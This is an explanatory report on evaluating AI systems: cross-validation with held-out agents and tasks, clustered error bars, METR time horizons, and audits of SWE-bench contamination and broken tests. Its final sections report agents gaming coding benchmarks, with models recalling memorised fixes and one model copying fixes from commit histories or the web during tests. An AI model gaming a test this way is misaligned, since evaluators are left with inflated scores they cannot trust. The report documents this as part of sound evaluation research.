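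The formula works because each fitted value is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, with weights that don't depend on those outcomes. Let h be the weight of a record's own outcome in its fitted value. The prediction from a fit without that record is:

left-out prediction = (fitted value − h × actual outcome) / (1 − h)

If the record's outcome had been exactly the left-out prediction, p, adding the record to the training data would leave the fit unchanged, because the fit would already pass through that point. The fitted value would then be p. Changing the outcome to p also replaces h × actual outcome with h × p in the original fitted value, so p = original fitted value − h × actual outcome + h × p. Solving for p gives the formula. For example, if the fitted value is 0.7, the outcome is 1 and h is 0.4, the left-out prediction is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

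Stock and colleagues extend this to all four settings with two-step kernel ridge regression. The first step generalises across rows and the second across columns, each with its own penalty. With agents as rows and tasks as columns, the fitted table is F = RYC, where Y is the table of outcomes, R holds the weights between agents and C holds the weights between tasks. Let r be the agent's weight on itself in R, and c the task's weight on itself in C. To get a left-out prediction, the analyst keeps only part of the fitted value and divides it by a correction.

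| What is new | Part of the fitted value to keep | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The part from all other cells | 1 − rc |
| The agent | The part from other agents | 1 − r |
| The task | The part from other tasks | 1 − c |
| Both | The part from other agents on other tasks | (1 − r)(1 − c) |

When both the agent and the task are new, the formula leaves out the same cells as the crossed folds do. For example, if r is 0.6, c is 0.5, and other agents on other tasks contribute 0.06 to the fitted value, the prediction is 0.06/(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.3.

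The usual alternative, Kronecker kernel ridge regression, applies a single penalty to all pairs and has a shortcut only when both entities are seen. On a dataset of 95 targets and 223 drugs, tuning and testing it with both entities new took 2.1 hours, compared with 3.2 seconds for the two-step method. On the dataset with 664 targets, it hadn't finished after three days, while the two-step method took 67 seconds.

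The formulas produce a prediction for each cell, so the analyst can calculate an AUC from those predictions. But the formulas require a complete table, and they leave out only one entity of each kind. If agent 4 is a slightly updated version of agent 3, leaving out agent 4 alone makes the test too easy. Stock and colleagues say that similar reasoning gives formulas for leaving out larger groups.

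### The best method can change with the setting

Suppose agents' scores on tasks have a total variance of 1.0, with 0.2 between agents, 0.4 between tasks and 0.4 noise. Task features, such as the time a person needs, explain half of the variance between tasks. One predictor uses only names, and estimates the level of each agent and each task from past results. Another estimates agents in the same way but predicts a task's level only from its features. If there are many past results, the expected squared errors are about:

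| What is new | Names only | Task features |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The agent | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The task | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 |

A company that compared these predictors with an item-level split would choose the one that uses only names, and would get worse forecasts on every new task. Stock and colleagues (2018) warn that ignoring the setting can lead to choosing the wrong model in this way.

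The 2016 experiments give weak evidence of a similar reversal on real data. On the dataset with 95 targets, the Kronecker method had the higher AUC when both entities were seen (0.948 compared with 0.942), while the two-step method had the higher AUC for new targets (0.870 compared with 0.828). The evidence is weak because the first difference is small and the AUCs aren't of the same type. Stock and colleagues pooled all pairs when both entities were seen, but averaged over targets when the targets were new. They also had more combinations of penalties to choose from for the two-step method, and its score is for the best one.

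Viljanen and colleagues provide a cleaner example, with the same type of score and the same training set in every setting. They used one measure of similarity between two drugs to predict another, with data on 2,967 drugs. One of their methods compares pairs by the differences between the two drugs' features. With more than 10,000 training pairs, it was slightly better than the others when both drugs had appeared in training, but the worst when one was new.

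The best penalty can depend on the setting too. Stock and colleagues found large differences between settings in the 2016 experiments, especially for the two-step method. In a later enzyme test in the same paper, a penalty tuned for the both-seen setting worked as well for new proteins as one tuned for new proteins. A developer can't tell in advance which result will apply, so it is safer to tune and compare methods in the setting where the system will be used.

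## How precise is a score from a small number of entities?

Even when a developer holds out the right kind of entity, the score depends on which entities happened to be in the test. The standard error of a score is the standard deviation the score would have if the study were repeated many times, with new entities drawn each time. A 95 per cent confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

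### Effective records

Suppose a company tests a finished filter for harmful requests on 1,000 requests from 20 new users, 50 from each, and the filter classifies 80 per cent of them correctly. If the results were independent, each would have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the standard error would be √(0.16/1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. But the filter is more accurate for some users than for others, so a user's later requests add less information than the first.

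The random-intercept model shows how much less. Let B and E now be the variances of the filter's results (right or wrong) between users and within them. The average of m results from one user has variance B + E/m, so the average over G users has variance (B + E/m)/G. Writing ρ for the intraclass correlation B/(B + E), this is the variance for independent results multiplied by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

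If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 1,000 requests then give the same precision as about 93 independent ones, and the standard error is √(0.16/93), or 4.2 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 72 to 88 per cent, compared with 77.5 to 82.5 if the requests were independent.

| Test set | Design effect | Effective records | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 users, 50 requests each | 10.8 | 93 | 4.2 points |
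| 20 users, 500 requests each | 100.8 | 99 | 4.0 points |
| 100 users, 10 requests each | 2.8 | 357 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 users, 1 request each | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |

Collecting ten times as many requests from the same 20 users barely reduces the standard error, because 20 users can never give more precision than 20/0.2 = 100 independent requests. Spreading the original 1,000 requests over 100 users halves the standard error. To reduce it to 2 points, the company could label 50 requests from each of 87 users (4,350 labels) or 10 from each of 112 users (1,120 labels).

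Unequal group sizes make the score less precise. When sizes differ, the m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of records. The three users in an earlier example had 80, 15 and 5 records, so m is 66.5. If ρ is 0.2, their 100 records give about as precise a score as seven independent records would.

### The clustered standard error

Analysts rarely know ρ, but they can estimate the standard error directly from the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups. For each entity, the analyst adds up the differences between its scores and the overall average. With n records in total, the formula is:

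clustered standard error = √(sum over entities of the squared totals) / n

Suppose the filter classifies ten requests from each of four users and gets 10, 9, 7 and 6 right. Its overall accuracy is 80 per cent, an average of 8 right per user, and the four users differ from that average by 2, 1, −1 and −2. The squares of these differences add up to 10, so the standard error clustered by user is √10/40, or 7.9 percentage points. Treating the 40 results as independent would give 6.3 points.

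Miller compares the two calculations on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error rises from 0.44 to 1.34 points when he clusters by passage. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, it rises from 0.86 to 1.62. By the design-effect formula, the MGSM figures imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.28. On RACE-H, another reading test, with only three or four questions per passage, the standard error rises only from 0.46 to 0.51.

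The analyst still has to decide what counts as a cluster. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a safety study, puts a prompt, its paraphrases and every response to them in one cluster, similar to the merged groups used for splitting. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can do the calculation, and its paper claims no new statistical method.

When two systems take the same test, the analyst should apply the formula to the difference between their scores on each record. The same entities tend to be hard for both systems, so part of the sampling error cancels. If each score has a standard error of 4.2 points and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a standard error of 4.2 points. It would be 5.9 points if each system were tested on a separate sample of users.

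### When there are only a few entities

The clustered formula underestimates the standard error when there are few entities, because it measures deviations from an average computed from those same entities, which makes the deviations too small. With G equal-sized groups, multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1) corrects this, and the standard error in the four-user example rises from 7.9 to 9.1 points. The usual multiplier of 1.96 also assumes the standard error is known exactly. With four users, the multiplier from the t distribution is 3.18. Together, the two corrections widen the interval from ±15 points to ±29.

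If users' averages are normally distributed, the uncorrected interval for four users would contain the true accuracy only about 81 per cent of the time, rather than the intended 95. With 20 users, the figure is about 93 per cent. The formula can also give a completely misleading result for an unlucky sample. If the filter had got exactly eight requests right for each of the four users, the clustered standard error would have been zero.

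Published checks of the method mostly involve many clusters. In a simulation in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025), clustered intervals contained the true value 95 per cent of the time, more often than intervals that ignored the clusters. But the simulation used 10,000 records in clusters of at most 100, so it never had fewer than about 100 clusters. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) proves that a similar method works for measures of predictive performance, but the proof assumes that the number of independent clusters keeps growing.

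The bootstrap is an alternative for scores without a simple formula. The analyst draws entities at random with replacement, keeps all of each one's records, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the recalculated scores form the interval. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how language models handle misleading context, resamples its 489 source clusters in this way and includes a model only if its results cover at least 20 of them. A minimum like this is sensible because four entities allow only 35 different resamples.

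### Crossed data

Suppose the 20 users had each sent the same 50 prompts. A hard prompt would then lower the results of all 20 users, and clustering by user would miss this. The two-way clustered variance is:

two-way variance = variance clustered by user + variance clustered by prompt − unclustered variance

Two results can be correlated if they share a user or a prompt. The first term covers pairs of results with the same user, and the second covers pairs with the same prompt. Both terms include each result paired with itself, so the formula subtracts those pairs once.

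If users account for 20 per cent of the variance in results and prompts for 30 per cent, the expected standard errors are:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Treat all 1,000 results as independent | 1.3 points |
| Cluster by prompt | 3.3 points |
| Cluster by user | 4.2 points |
| Cluster by both | 5.1 points |

The two-way figure is right if the company wants to know about new users sending new prompts. If the product will only receive these 50 prompts, clustering by user is enough. The two-way version needs a reasonable number of both users and prompts, and in a small table the subtraction can produce a negative variance.

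### The average user and the next user

A confidence interval for average accuracy doesn't tell a company how well its filter will work for the next customer. Suppose accuracy averages 70 per cent over all users, with a standard deviation of 10 points between them. The between-user variance B is then 0.01, and the variance within users is about 0.20. The interval for the average depends on (B + E/m)/G, as before. An interval for the next user's accuracy has to include B itself as well, since nobody knows whether that user will be easy or hard:

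variance for the next user = B + (B + E/m)/G

The table gives 95 per cent intervals, assuming for simplicity that the company knows both variances and that users' accuracies are roughly normally distributed.

| Test set | Average over all users | Next user |
|---|---|---|
| 20 users, 50 records each | ±5.2 points | ±20.3 points |
| 20 users, 5,000 records each | ±4.4 points | ±20.1 points |
| 2,000 users, 50 records each | ±0.5 points | ±19.6 points |

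Even with 100,000 records, the second interval is about 20 points either way, because it mostly reflects real differences between users. It would narrow only if the filter worked more evenly across users, or if features could be used to predict which users are hard. The company also shouldn't use the raw spread of the measured accuracies as the spread between users, because the raw spread includes noise. With 50 records per user, the measured accuracies have a standard deviation of about 11.8 points, compared with a true spread of 10 points.

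A cruder bound doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed. If the entities are exchangeable and have equal numbers of records, the next one is as likely as any other to have the worst score. After 20 users, the chance that the next user's score is worse than all of theirs is at most 1 in 21. After five attack datasets, the chance is at most 1 in 6, so a classifier's worst score on five datasets is weak evidence about its worst score in use.

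### Why fold scores are not independent

So far we have assumed that the filter is already trained and fixed. Cross-validation trains a different filter for each fold, and these filters share much of their training data. With five folds, any two training sets have three quarters of their records in common. Each record also helps to train the filters tested on the other four folds.

Developers often calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the k fold scores by √k, as if the folds were independent experiments. Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet examined this practice in 2004, and *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) sets out their analysis. With n records in total and s in each fold, the variance of the cross-validation score is:

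variance = [σ² + (s − 1)ω + (n − s)γ] / n

Here σ² is the variance of the error on one record, ω is the covariance between two errors in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between two errors in different folds. The usual calculation underestimates the variance by γ. For example, suppose each of five fold scores has a standard deviation of 3 points and any two have a correlation of 0.2. The usual calculation gives a standard error of about 1.2 points, but the correct figure is 1.8.

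Bengio and Grandvalet also proved that no estimator of the score's variance based on a single run of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution of the data, as recounted in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026). Let μ be the expected error. The average squared error estimates σ² + μ², the average product of errors within folds estimates ω + μ², and the average product across folds estimates γ + μ². If σ², ω and γ were all larger by some amount and μ² were smaller by the same amount, all three averages would have the same expected values. But the score's variance would be larger by that amount, so the variance can't be determined from these averages. Holding out whole entities doesn't remove the difficulty, because the training sets for different folds still share entities.

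Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, simulated 90 records with 1,000 features each and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The intervals were meant to miss the true error 10 per cent of the time but missed it 31 per cent of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate.

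They also proved that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, cross-validation estimates the average error over training sets better than it estimates the error of the one model that the developer will use. This supports defining the target as that average, as Rabinowicz and Rosset do. The fitted model's error depends on its coefficients, whereas the cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, the parts of the outcomes that the model fails to fit. In this setting, coefficients and residuals are independent once the features are known. A lucky training set can therefore produce an unusually good model without improving its cross-validation score.

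To get better intervals, Bates and colleagues set aside one fold at a time, run cross-validation on the rest, and measure how far the resulting estimate is from the error on the fold set aside. They call this nested cross-validation, but it measures uncertainty and is different from the procedure of the same name described earlier, which chooses settings. In many of their examples, the intervals had roughly the right coverage. Their records were independent, so a developer with grouped data would have to set aside whole groups.

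### Very small test sets

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, offers a rule of thumb for anyone who can't calculate a trustworthy interval. He simulated a classifier with a true accuracy of about 75 per cent and compared its cross-validation score with its accuracy on 10,000 new samples. Drawing also on brain-imaging data, he concluded that researchers should expect these 90 per cent bounds:

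| Independent samples | Bounds on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

For grouped data, the first column refers to effective records. The 1,000 requests from 20 users counted as about 93 effective records, so a cross-validated score would be uncertain by about 10 points. A finished filter tested on the same requests has narrower 90 per cent bounds, of about 7 points, because refitting adds no variation. Varoquaux also found that bounds calculated from the spread across folds were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. *Validating the Validation* (2019) adapted his simulation to AUC and also found that the error bars were often too narrow.

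Imprecise scores also make it easier to find a good result by trying many methods. Varoquaux used brain scans of one person looking at faces and places, and swapped the labels in half of the sessions so that no method should beat 50 per cent. He tried almost 50 standard combinations of classifier and settings. With 12 sessions of data, their scores ranged from 44 to 52 per cent, but with four sessions the best reached 71 per cent.

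In the exchange with Saeb's group, Varoquaux advised against leave-one-out cross-validation and recommended test sets of 10 to 20 per cent of the data. Little warned that leaving out one person at a time gives imprecise averages. For independent records, however, O'Connell and Speiser prove that, to a first approximation, the variance of k-fold cross-validation doesn't depend on the number of folds, and that under further conditions leave-one-out has the smallest variance. In theory, repeated random splits are noisier because they test some records more often than others.

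These positions conflict less than they seem to. O'Connell and Speiser's leave-one-out result applies to averages over records, such as accuracy. For AUC, they find that ordinary k-fold compares each positive case only with negative cases in the same fold, so more and smaller folds add noise. Varoquaux's advice is therefore sounder for AUC than for accuracy. The variance that worries Little comes mainly from having few, very different people, and larger folds of the same people wouldn't remove it. In Varoquaux's own simulation, 50 random splits gave only slightly narrower error bars than leave-one-out.

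### METR's time horizons

METR's estimates of what AI agents can do are based on a modest number of entities. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and ran each agent about eight times on each task. They fitted a curve of the agent's success rate against the time a person needs. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve falls to 50 per cent.

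The tasks are nested in families of similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes. To allow for this, Kwa and colleagues use a bootstrap with three levels:

1. Draw task families at random with replacement.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks with replacement.
3. Within each task drawn, draw the agent's runs with replacement.
4. Recalculate the result, and repeat all the steps 10,000 times.

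The first step matters most, because it shows how the result might have changed with other families. METR's current suite has 228 tasks in 79 families, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). Steps 2 and 3 may make the interval slightly too wide, because the observed differences between families already include some variation from tasks and runs, which these steps add again.

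Running the agents more often would add little. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging eight answers per question removes 58 per cent of the variance, and averaging an unlimited number would remove 67 per cent. METR's repeated runs also tend to give the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 per cent of the sets of runs by one agent on one task were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60 per cent they would have expected if runs were independent and success depended only on the agent and the task's length.

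METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is about 6.5 times the lower one, or 2.7 doublings. Tasks that an agent nearly always completes provide little information about where its success rate falls to one half, so the estimate depends heavily on the longest tasks. Those take people up to about 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval is extrapolated beyond the data. Narrowing the interval would require new families of long tasks.

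METR can estimate the trend in horizons more precisely than any one agent's horizon. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every agent's estimate, so much of the error cancels in comparisons between agents, as it does when two filters are tested on the same users. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days.

The bootstrap repeats the same analysis on every resample, so its intervals leave out any error in the shape of the curve. When Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve, the new estimates for some agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes fell outside METR's 95 per cent intervals. The intervals also describe average success on tasks of a given length, and the next task may be much easier or harder than average. For a new task from a new family, Nguyen and Fithian plot a band of one standard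 deviation on either side of the expected difficulty, and under their model about a third of such tasks would fall outside it.

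## What happens when whole tasks or benchmarks are held out in capability testing?

A time horizon lets a company predict how often an agent will succeed on tasks of a given length, but not which of those tasks it will solve. Predicting success on a particular task requires more information about that task. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) built such a predictor for coding tasks and tested it with four kinds of data split, finding that its accuracy depended heavily on what they held out.

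### How the predictor works

The researchers start with public records of which agents solved which tasks. They then take three steps:

1. Fit the Rasch model to these records to estimate the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties.
2. Fit a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) that predicts the difficulties from features of the tasks.
3. For a new task, predict the difficulty from its features and put it into the Rasch formula with the agent's ability.

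The regression uses two kinds of feature, embeddings and ratings. To get the embedding, the researchers have a language model read the task, its reference solution and a question about how hard the task is, then record the model's internal activations at the end of the text as a long list of numbers. The ratings cover 15 scales. Claude Opus 4.6 rates the task on twelve of them, such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs and how complex the solution is. GPT-5.4 explores the code and rates the other three, including the size of the codebase.

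For agents, the method uses only names, but it estimates separate abilities for the language model and the scaffold, and adds them:

ability of agent = ability of language model + ability of scaffold

Different leaderboards rarely list the same agents, but they often list the same language models, which lets the researchers put several benchmarks on one scale. The sum also predicts the ability of a new pairing of a known language model with a known scaffold.

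The evidence that the two abilities combine additively is weak. Using the larger of the two instead of their sum gave almost the same AUC on held-out responses from SWE-bench Verified (0.937 versus 0.939). Also, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once in the combined data, which is too little to estimate their abilities accurately.

### Four splits

In SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, agents must resolve issues in real software repositories. In GSO they must make programs run faster, and in Terminal-Bench 2.0 they must complete tasks on the command line. The table shows the AUC on each benchmark, using the embedding and ratings together wherever the tasks are new.

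| Held out | Benchmark | Baseline | Predictor | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random responses | SWE-bench Verified | – | 0.939 | 0.945 |
| Random responses | SWE-bench Pro | – | 0.870 | 0.919 |
| Random responses | GSO | – | 0.810 | 0.920 |
| Random responses | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | – | 0.925 | 0.935 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
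| Tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| Agents | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Agents | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| The whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| The whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

On SWE-bench Pro, the AUC was 0.870 when random responses were held out, 0.763 for new tasks and 0.674 when the predictor had no results from the benchmark. The baseline for new tasks is each agent's average success rate on other tasks, so it can rank agents but not tasks. For a new benchmark, the baseline is the language model's success rate on other benchmarks.

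To get the upper bound, the researchers fitted the same kind of model to all the data, including the test responses. No real predictor has that advantage, so the bound makes the remaining errors look larger than they are. An ordinary Rasch model that hadn't seen the test responses, but had other results for each task and agent, scored 0.875 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.814 on GSO. The task features closed about half the gap between the baseline and that model's score on SWE-bench Pro, and about 70 per cent of it on GSO.

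The results for new agents are less impressive than they look because the baseline is already high. The baseline ignores the agent and predicts each task's average success rate, which works well because a task that is easy for one agent is usually easy for others. The test agents were also new only as combinations of a language model and a scaffold, since Ge and colleagues left out any agent whose language model or scaffold was missing from the training data. If we treat language models and scaffolds as the two kinds of entity, this is the setting in which neither is new. The 0.930 result doesn't extend to newly released language models, because the method has no ability estimate for them and so can't make predictions.

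Even for known components, running the agent on a few dozen tasks makes the prediction unnecessary. The researchers tested this on 30 held-out pairings on SWE-bench Verified. Before the agent ran any tasks, its predicted ability was off by 0.79 on average, on the same scale as the abilities and difficulties. An evaluator who knew nothing about the agent and picked tasks at random needed about ten tasks to estimate its ability as accurately. After about 40 tasks, starting from the prediction made little difference to the estimate.

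Holding out a whole benchmark also changed which features worked best. On SWE-bench Pro, the embedding and ratings together scored higher than the ratings alone when only the tasks were new (0.763 versus 0.743), but lower when the whole benchmark was new (0.674 versus 0.696). The order reversed on GSO too. An embedding contains far more numbers than the 15 ratings do, so the regression may have used it to fit peculiarities of the training benchmarks, but Ge and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

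These benchmark-level results are also imprecise. On GSO, the combined features beat the baseline by 0.082, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.010 to 0.149. That interval accounts for the choice of tasks within GSO, but not for the choice of GSO as the held-out benchmark. Only two benchmarks were held out, so even if the next one is exchangeable with them, the predictor has a one in three chance of doing worse on it than on either of these.

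Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, found higher scores across mathematics benchmarks. They label each question with the abilities it requires, from a list of 35, and estimate how strong each of 41 language models is in each ability. For unseen questions, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.89 when they came from the same benchmark as the training data and 0.77 to 0.86 when they came from a different one. All three benchmarks test mathematics, so they differ less from one another than fixing bugs differs from speeding up programs.

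### Issues from the same repository

The score of 0.841 for new tasks on SWE-bench Verified may be higher than it would be for tasks from new repositories. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, all 500 tasks come from 12 repositories, an average of about 42 each. Ge and colleagues divide the tasks into five folds at random and don't mention grouping them by repository. Even a repository with ten tasks has about a one in two million chance of falling entirely within one fold, so nearly every test task has training tasks from the same repository.

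The predictor's inputs also reveal which repository a task comes from. The prompt for the ratings includes the repository's name, and the embedded reference solution includes the paths of the changed files. If issues in one repository tend to be easy, the regression can learn this and apply it to held-out issues from that repository. We don't know how much of the improvement from 0.718 to 0.841 comes from this, because the researchers report no score for held-out repositories.

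The random split is appropriate for a benchmark designer who wants to add more issues from the same 12 repositories, but one who wants to add new repositories should hold out one repository at a time. The result would be imprecise with only 12 repositories, but the test would need only the results of existing agent runs.

The features can also contain information that a user won't have. A benchmark designer has a reference solution for each task, but a company deciding whether to give a job to an agent usually doesn't have one. In a separate test on SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.845 with ratings based on all available information and 0.786 with ratings based only on the problem statement. The lower figure is closer to what the company should expect.

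The researchers also used test tasks to make some of their choices. They picked the embedding model from 17 candidates by comparing scores on held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks. They picked the 15 ratings using a different random seed from the final experiment, but changing the seed only sorts the same tasks into different folds. Choosing the embedding model this way probably added little bias, because the candidates' AUCs ranged only from 0.791 to 0.824.

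### Stricter and stricter splits on BIG-bench

Researchers had already seen accuracy fall with stricter splits. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large set of tasks contributed by many researchers. Each result is one language model's score on one task. The predictor estimates each score from the model's family (such as GPT-3), its number of parameters, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

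With a random split, the training data often include results very similar to the one being predicted. For example, the predictor might estimate a model's score on a task with two worked examples after training on the same model's scores on that task with one and three. Ye and colleagues made prediction harder by keeping more and more related results together when they split the data. The table shows R², the share of the variance in scores that the predictor explains, for a neural network and for boosted trees (a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones).

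| Results kept on the same side of the split | Neural network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| All model sizes, for one family, task and number of examples | 0.939 | 0.923 |
| All numbers of examples, for one model and task | 0.925 | 0.910 |
| All sizes and numbers of examples, for one family and task | 0.892 | 0.821 |
| All results of a third of the families on a third of the tasks | 0.860 | 0.771 |

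The neural network's typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.050 on the random split to 0.084 on the strictest one. The neural network was clearly better than the other method on the strictest split, but the two were equally good on the random split, so a developer who ran only the random split would have had no reason to prefer the neural network.

Even in the strictest split, the training data includes results for every held-out family on other tasks and for every held-out task from other families. The study also treats each subtask as a separate task, so three-digit addition can be in the training data while two-digit addition is in the test data. Ye and colleagues noticed that predictions tended to be accurate when the training data included a similar model family or a similar task, such as another subtask of the same task.

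They came closer to testing predictions for a new model when they held out all the results of one large model and trained on the rest. R² was 0.70 for the largest GPT-3 model and only 0.15 for the largest PaLM model. They had chosen the predictor's settings using a tenth of the training data. When they instead chose them using a tenth of the held-out model's results, without training on those results, R² for PaLM rose to 0.57. A developer could easily mistake this gain, which came from tuning alone, for an ability to predict the results of larger models.

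The study also used the strictest split to search for a small set of tasks to run on a new model family. The predictor recovered the other scores about as well from eight well-chosen tasks as from the 24 in BIG-bench Hard, a popular selection of difficult tasks that was not designed for this purpose.

### Keeping tasks out of the AI system's training

In all of these studies, the researchers held tasks out of the predictor's training data, but the language models may have trained on those tasks. Keeping tasks out of a language model's training data requires a separate effort.

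Early developers of instruction tuning, which trains language models to follow written instructions, grouped datasets by the kind of task and left whole groups out of the training. The best-known examples are FLAN, from Google, and T0, from the BigScience research collaboration, both from 2021. For example, to test whether a model could judge if one sentence follows from another, both projects left every dataset of that kind out of the instruction tuning. However, the split did not cover the pretraining text, which could still contain similar material.

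SWE-bench Pro holds out whole repositories. It publishes tasks from one set and withholds tasks from others, including private company code. A model trained on the public repositories can still be tested on code from elsewhere, provided the withheld tasks stay out of its training data.

### OpenAI's audits

Benchmarks built from public code are hard to keep out of training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for signs that language models had trained on the benchmark's answers. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the reference solution and the tests, and had 15 turns to get another model to reveal details of the task. A judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the other model too much information.

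OpenAI probed one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced both from the task's identifier alone.

This is strong evidence that the models had trained on some of the material, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model could reproduce, or compare the scores with those on similar tasks the models couldn't have seen. It says models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but gives no figures.

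The same audit found that many tasks were unfair. OpenAI selected 138 that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, or about 82 tasks, which is about 16 per cent of the full set of 500. The 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks for their difficulty and didn't audit the other 362.

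The most common flaw was a test that accepts only one way of writing the fix. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. An agent can pass only by guessing the name or by having already seen it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that wasn't in the description. The model's reasoning included that parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

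Flaws like these may also explain part of Ge and colleagues' results. When they added ratings based on the tests, the AUC on SWE-bench Verified rose from 0.797 to 0.833. A test that requires an unmentioned function name makes a task harder in a way that can't be seen from the problem statement. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same addition raised the AUC by only 0.001. Nobody has checked whether flawed tests account for the difference between the two benchmarks.

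OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. When it probed models on that benchmark, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken.

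OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of the benchmark by one person, who judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's category of broken tasks is broader because it also includes tasks with tests so lenient that incomplete fixes can pass.

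OpenAI reported that the best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3 per cent, which is about 587 passes and 144 failures. Even if all the failures were among the 200 tasks that the first review found to be broken, the best model would still have passed about 56 of those tasks. Lenient tests were the main problem in only about 30 of the 200, so the model passed at least 26 or so tasks with other faults, such as tests that enforce unstated details. It could have guessed well, memorised the fix or looked it up.

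The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes to the code.

According to the blog of the company Hyrax (2026), the coding software maker Cursor found that Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix from the commit history or the web in 63 per cent of its successful attempts. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. These figures are second-hand, and Cursor trains models that compete with Opus 4.8 Max, though it reported a similar drop for its own model.

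If the figures are right, the model looked up the fix for about 55 per cent of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points when it couldn't look up fixes. It could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer, although it may have remembered some of the fixes from training. Holding tasks out of the training data wouldn't have prevented the copying, because the answers were available during the test.

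### What a private task set secures

If a benchmark's tasks and solutions have never been online, they can't enter training data through the public web, and an agent can't look up the solutions there during the test. OpenAI therefore recommends that experts write tasks privately, as they did for GDPval, its benchmark of professional work. Trained reviewers grade the answers, which avoids some problems with automatic tests but costs more.

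Tests from a private repository can still be unfair. According to OpenAI, many of the flaws in SWE-bench Pro arose because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change to the code. Private tests can have the same problem, and outsiders can't inspect them. The LessWrong audit was possible only because the tasks were public. A private repository's commit history may also contain the fix, so the evaluator still has to remove it before the agent starts work.

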